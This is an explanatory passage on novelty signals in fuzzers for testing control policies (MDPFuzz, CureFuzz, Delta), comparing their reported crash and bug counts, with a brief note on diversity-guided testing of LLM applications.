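If one push on the lander earns 200 points and a slightly different push earns 50, the first has high energy. Measuring energy takes an extra episode for each input in the pool.

Novelty has less influence in MDPFuzz than in novelty search, where it determines which candidates become parents. It can get an input into MDPFuzz's pool, but energy alone determines how often the fuzzer picks that input afterwards.

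### Unlikely sequences of states

MDPFuzz judges an episode by the whole sequence of states the policy went through. It estimates how likely that sequence is, given the sequences recorded so far, and treats an unlikely one as novel. The density of a sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, … is

p(s₀) · ∏ₜ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ)

The fuzzer computes the density of a sequence of states by multiplying the density of the first state by the density of each later state given the one before it. This relies on the Markov property, which says that the next state depends only on the current one, so the fuzzer only has to model single states and pairs of consecutive states.

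Two Gaussian mixture models estimate the density of each sequence. Each model describes a cloud of points as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. A sequence counts as novel if its density is below 0.01. In an example from Pang and colleagues, a new sequence has a density of 0.008, so its input enters the pool. After the models update, the density rises to 0.048, and similar sequences no longer count as novel.

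Pang and colleagues chose this signal partly for speed. In a driving task, it took 0.25 seconds per sequence, however many sequences the fuzzer had already run. Measuring the distance to each earlier sequence took 54 seconds with 1,000 sequences and 157 seconds with 3,000. These slow times probably reflect an inefficient program. Each sequence had 100 states of 17 numbers, so comparing it with 1,000 others state by state takes 1.7 million subtractions, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. Speed isn't a problem when each descriptor has only two numbers.

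A product of 100 factors is also a fragile measure. If every factor after the first is 0.9, the product is about 0.00003 times the first factor, and if every one is 1.1, it is about 12,500 times the first factor. When Mazouni and colleagues re-implemented the fuzzer for *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, most densities were close to zero or infinity. Changing the threshold from 0.01 to 0.1 or 1 made little difference.

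The choice of units affects a sequence's density even more than it affects neighbour distances. Recording one of the state's numbers in a unit one tenth the size divides every factor in the density by ten, so the density of a 100-state sequence is divided by 10¹⁰⁰. That could make every sequence count as novel.

### The same fuzzer without the mixture models

Pang and colleagues used MDPFuzz to test five policies for 12 hours each. Two drove cars in the CARLA simulator, one steered aircraft away from collisions (ACAS Xu), one moved three agents to landmarks without collisions (Coop Navi), and one controlled the two-legged walker. MDPFuzz found between 81 and 162 crashes per policy on average. For one of the driving policies, two hours of random sampling beforehand had found one crash.

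The fuzzer found fewer crashes on every policy when it used only the reward rule, without the novelty signal. On ACAS Xu, the two versions found similar numbers of crashes in the first four hours. After that, the version without novelty found hardly any new crashes, while the full version found 37 more.

Mazouni and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their replicability study. They found that the published code included a version without novelty only for the walker, and that this version still calculated the densities before ignoring them. They suspect the original experiment did the same on every task. If so, the version without novelty never gained the time it should have saved by skipping that calculation.

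Researchers first repaired the published MDPFuzz code and reran it on four tasks. Without its mixture models, the fuzzer found more failures on three of the tasks. The models helped only on the fourth, CARLA. The version without them usually needed less than six hours to run as many tests as MDPFuzz ran in 12. It was also ahead on those three tasks from the start of fuzzing, so speed was not the only reason for its lead.

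They then wrote both versions from scratch and gave each 5,000 tests on seven tasks. This comparison evaluates the novelty signal without counting the time it takes to compute.

| Task | Failures without the mixture models, compared with MDPFuzz |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 175% more |
| CARLA | 33% more |
| Walker, Coop Navi, Cart Pole, Lunar Lander, Taxi | No significant difference |

Both versions beat random testing on every task except Lunar Lander, where all three methods performed equally. The mixture models more than doubled the total running time on every task except CARLA. Mazouni and colleagues also tried 20 combinations of the models' settings, and none made the signal worthwhile.

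One likely reason the signal can reduce the number of failures found is that it adds to the pool inputs that lead to unusual but safe episodes. The fuzzer then uses some of its tests on mutations of these harmless inputs instead of inputs that have lowered the reward, much as novelty search explores soft landings.

On CARLA, the mixture models came out ahead with the repaired code but not with the new implementation, and this difference remains unexplained. The published code caps each ratio at 1, unlike the published formula, and updates the models with only some of the states. These changes may have helped on CARLA, but with three runs per version the difference could also be chance.

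These results concern the number of failures. The replicability study did not count kinds of failure, although it plotted the failing inputs in two dimensions. In CARLA and Coop Navi, the failures found by random testing were widely spread, while those found by both fuzzers clustered. On four of the other tasks, the failures from all three methods were evenly mixed. Pang and colleagues had reported that the novelty signal made the fuzzer cover a larger space of sequences, but they judged this using the same mixture models that guided the search.

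### Imitating a random network

CureFuzz, which He, Yang and colleagues (2025) present in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, replaces the mixture models with the kind of network pair that Salehi and colleagues used for novelty search without an archive: a fixed random network T and a network P that learns to imitate it. CureFuzz feeds them every state of the episode instead of a descriptor, and the novelty of an episode with n states is

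i(x) = (1/n) Σₜ ‖T(sₜ) − P(sₜ)‖²

The amount of computation this takes depends on the size of the networks and the length of the episode, not on how many episodes came before.

Averaging the error over an episode can hide a brief unusual event. Suppose 95 states have an error of 0.1 and five states just before a near-crash have an error of 1. The episode scores 0.145, less than an uneventful episode in which every state has an error of 0.2. Unlike MDPFuzz's density, the score also depends very little on the order of the states.

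CureFuzz uses novelty both to admit inputs to the pool and to select them. Its energy is

E(x) = e^(−αR) + e^(βi) + γd

where R is the reward, i is the novelty, and d is how far the final state moves after a tiny change to the input. The constants α, β and γ set the weights.

He, Yang and colleagues compared CureFuzz with MDPFuzz and with G-Model, which uses a generative model to create varied situations. They ran each method five times for 12 hours. To count distinct crashes, they divided each dimension of the state space into 100 intervals and counted the grid cells that contained a crash.

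| Policy | Crashes: MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz | Distinct crashes: MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 | 29.8 | 20.6 | 89.4 |
| CARLA, learned from an expert driver | 86 | 113 | 181 | 21.6 | 23.4 | 60.0 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 138 | 268 | 9.0 | 6.6 | 17.0 |
| Coop Navi | 52 | 185 | 85 | 52.4 | 184.6 | 85.3 |

On the walker, whose obstacle types do not divide into intervals, CureFuzz found 658 crashes, compared with 281 for G-Model and 126 for MDPFuzz.

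G-Model won on Coop Navi by finding many crashes with agents near the edge of the permitted area, while CureFuzz's crashes were more spread out. The grid doesn't show this difference in spread because its cells are so small that nearly every crash falls in its own cell. On the first CARLA policy, CureFuzz's threefold lead over MDPFuzz on the fine grid nearly disappears with only five intervals per dimension, where CureFuzz reached 10 cells and MDPFuzz 9.

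CureFuzz differs from MDPFuzz in its energy formula as well as its novelty signal, so its better results can't be credited to its novelty networks alone. MDPFuzz may also be a weak baseline, because the replicability study found that removing its mixture models makes it faster and no worse at finding failures.

### Removing novelty from a differential tester

Delta (He, Shi and colleagues, *Learning from the Test*, 2026) uses the same pair of networks in a search for optimality bugs. An optimality bug is a situation in which another agent, the challenger, earns more reward than the policy under test. The policy may still have completed the task safely, so counts of optimality bugs are not comparable with counts of crashes.

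Delta first runs CureFuzz for two hours and records every episode. It trains the challenger on these recordings, then starts both agents from the same situations. Its energy formula is

E(x) = α · D(x) + β · e^(R_c − R_p) + λ · (1 − I(x))

D is the average network error along the policy's episode. R_c and R_p are the rewards of the challenger and the policy, and regret is their exponential difference. I is the share of the policy's visited regions that the challenger also visited. An input enters the pool if its D is above the pool's average, the challenger earned more reward than the policy, or its I is below the pool's average.

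He, Shi and colleagues removed one term at a time and averaged the results of five two-hour runs. They again counted occupied grid cells to measure distinct bugs, this time in the space of starting situations.

| Task | All bugs: Delta | Without novelty | Without regret | Distinct bugs: Delta | Without novelty | Without regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 106 | 94 | 75 | 81 | 39 | 63 |
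| Mountain Car | 3,752 | 2,373 | 2,328 | 58 | 44 | 48 |
| Acrobot | 5,450 | 2,963 | 2,238 | 467 | 343 | 409 |
| Hopper | 1,739 | 1,465 | 1,410 | 1,649 | 1,329 | 1,299 |
| Walker2D | 1,543 | 1,252 | 1,009 | 1,508 | 1,236 | 896 |

Removing regret reduced the number of bugs found more than removing novelty did on every task. For distinct bugs, removing novelty had the larger effect on the three simpler tasks (Cart Pole, Mountain Car and Acrobot, which involves swinging up a pendulum). The effect was clearest on Cart Pole, where removing novelty reduced the number of bugs by only 11% but halved the number of distinct bugs. This is what one would expect if the objective finds failures and novelty makes them more varied.

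On the two walking robots, regret also mattered more for finding distinct bugs. But nearly every bug occupied its own cell, so the distinct count was close to the total. The regret term may also have outweighed novelty during selection. These robots earn over 3,000 points per episode, and a difference of 50 points gives a regret of about 5 × 10²¹. Unless the program limits this number, novelty would affect admission to the pool but would rarely affect which parent is chosen.

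He, Shi and colleagues also clustered the policy's trajectories on the situations that Delta found. The thousands of bugs on Mountain Car formed only three or four behavioural patterns. On Hopper, the number of patterns fell from 1,030 to 57 as they loosened the rule for merging clusters. They did not cluster the results of the versions with a term removed, so the evidence that novelty increases the variety of starting situations does not show that it makes the behaviour more varied.

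The same study compared the two novelty signals again by running CureFuzz and MDPFuzz with the challenger as the test oracle. CureFuzz averaged more bugs on four tasks, including 815 to 674 on Hopper, and MDPFuzz found more on Acrobot, 3,869 to 2,557. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so CureFuzz did not have the large lead in optimality bugs that it had in crashes.

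### Diversity in tests of language-model applications

In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots handle malicious questions and how in-car assistants handle requests. They turned each test input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and rewarded inputs for their distance to the nearest archived failure. This reward resembles a novelty score with k = 1, but is computed on inputs instead of behaviours. Adding it to a failure objective generally reduced the number of failures found. With GPT-4o answering malicious questions, the search for failures alone found 216, the two versions with diversity found 96 and 114, and random sampling found 77. They then drew equal numbers of failures from each method and counted the clusters these failures reached. Averaged over all the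 systems, the search for failures alone reached 72% of the clusters, the two versions with diversity reached 77% and 78%, and random sampling reached 78%. Because the samples were equal in size, these percentages measure variety per failure, not how many kinds of failure each method found in total.

### How these signals compare with nearest neighbours

None of the fuzzers' novelty signals needs a hand-made descriptor. This is their main practical advantage, because novelty search's results on the walker depended heavily on the descriptor. However, a fuzzer that measures novelty from the policy's raw states also rewards differences unrelated to failure, such as a lander drifting through an unusual part of the sky. The tester still has to choose how to scale the numbers in the state.

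In many dimensions, nearest-neighbour distances become too similar to rank cases reliably. For a mixture model, the number of values to learn grows with the square of the number of dimensions. A walker state has 24 numbers, so a pair of states has 48, and ten clusters that allow for correlations between all of these numbers need about 12,000 values. The networks scale better, since adding a number to the state only adds connections to their first layer, but this doesn't guarantee that their error remains a good measure of novelty. CureFuzz's results on CARLA are encouraging, but Delta's experiment removed the novelty term without trying neighbour distance in its place.

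The signals also differ in whether familiar behaviour can become novel again. If the archive keeps every case, a behaviour's k-nearest-neighbour score can never rise, because a new entry can only replace a more distant neighbour. The score can rise if the archive discards cases. A mixture model's total probability is fixed, so learning new sequences can lower the density of old ones. In Pang and colleagues' example, the old sequence's density would only have to fall from 0.048 to below 0.01 for it to count as novel again.

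A network can forget old states too, because training on new ones changes the same weights. The opposite error is also possible in CureFuzz, whose two networks have the same structure. P could in principle learn to copy T everywhere, including on states that no episode has reached. CureFuzz compares novelty with a preset threshold, so fewer inputs would then enter the pool for being novel. Delta avoids this by comparing each input with the pool's average.

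He, Shi and colleagues argue that the error stays low in well-explored regions because similar states produce similar outputs, but they did not measure whether it stays low as training continues. A tester could check this by saving the first hundred episodes and recalculating their novelty after every thousand tests, which would require no further simulation.
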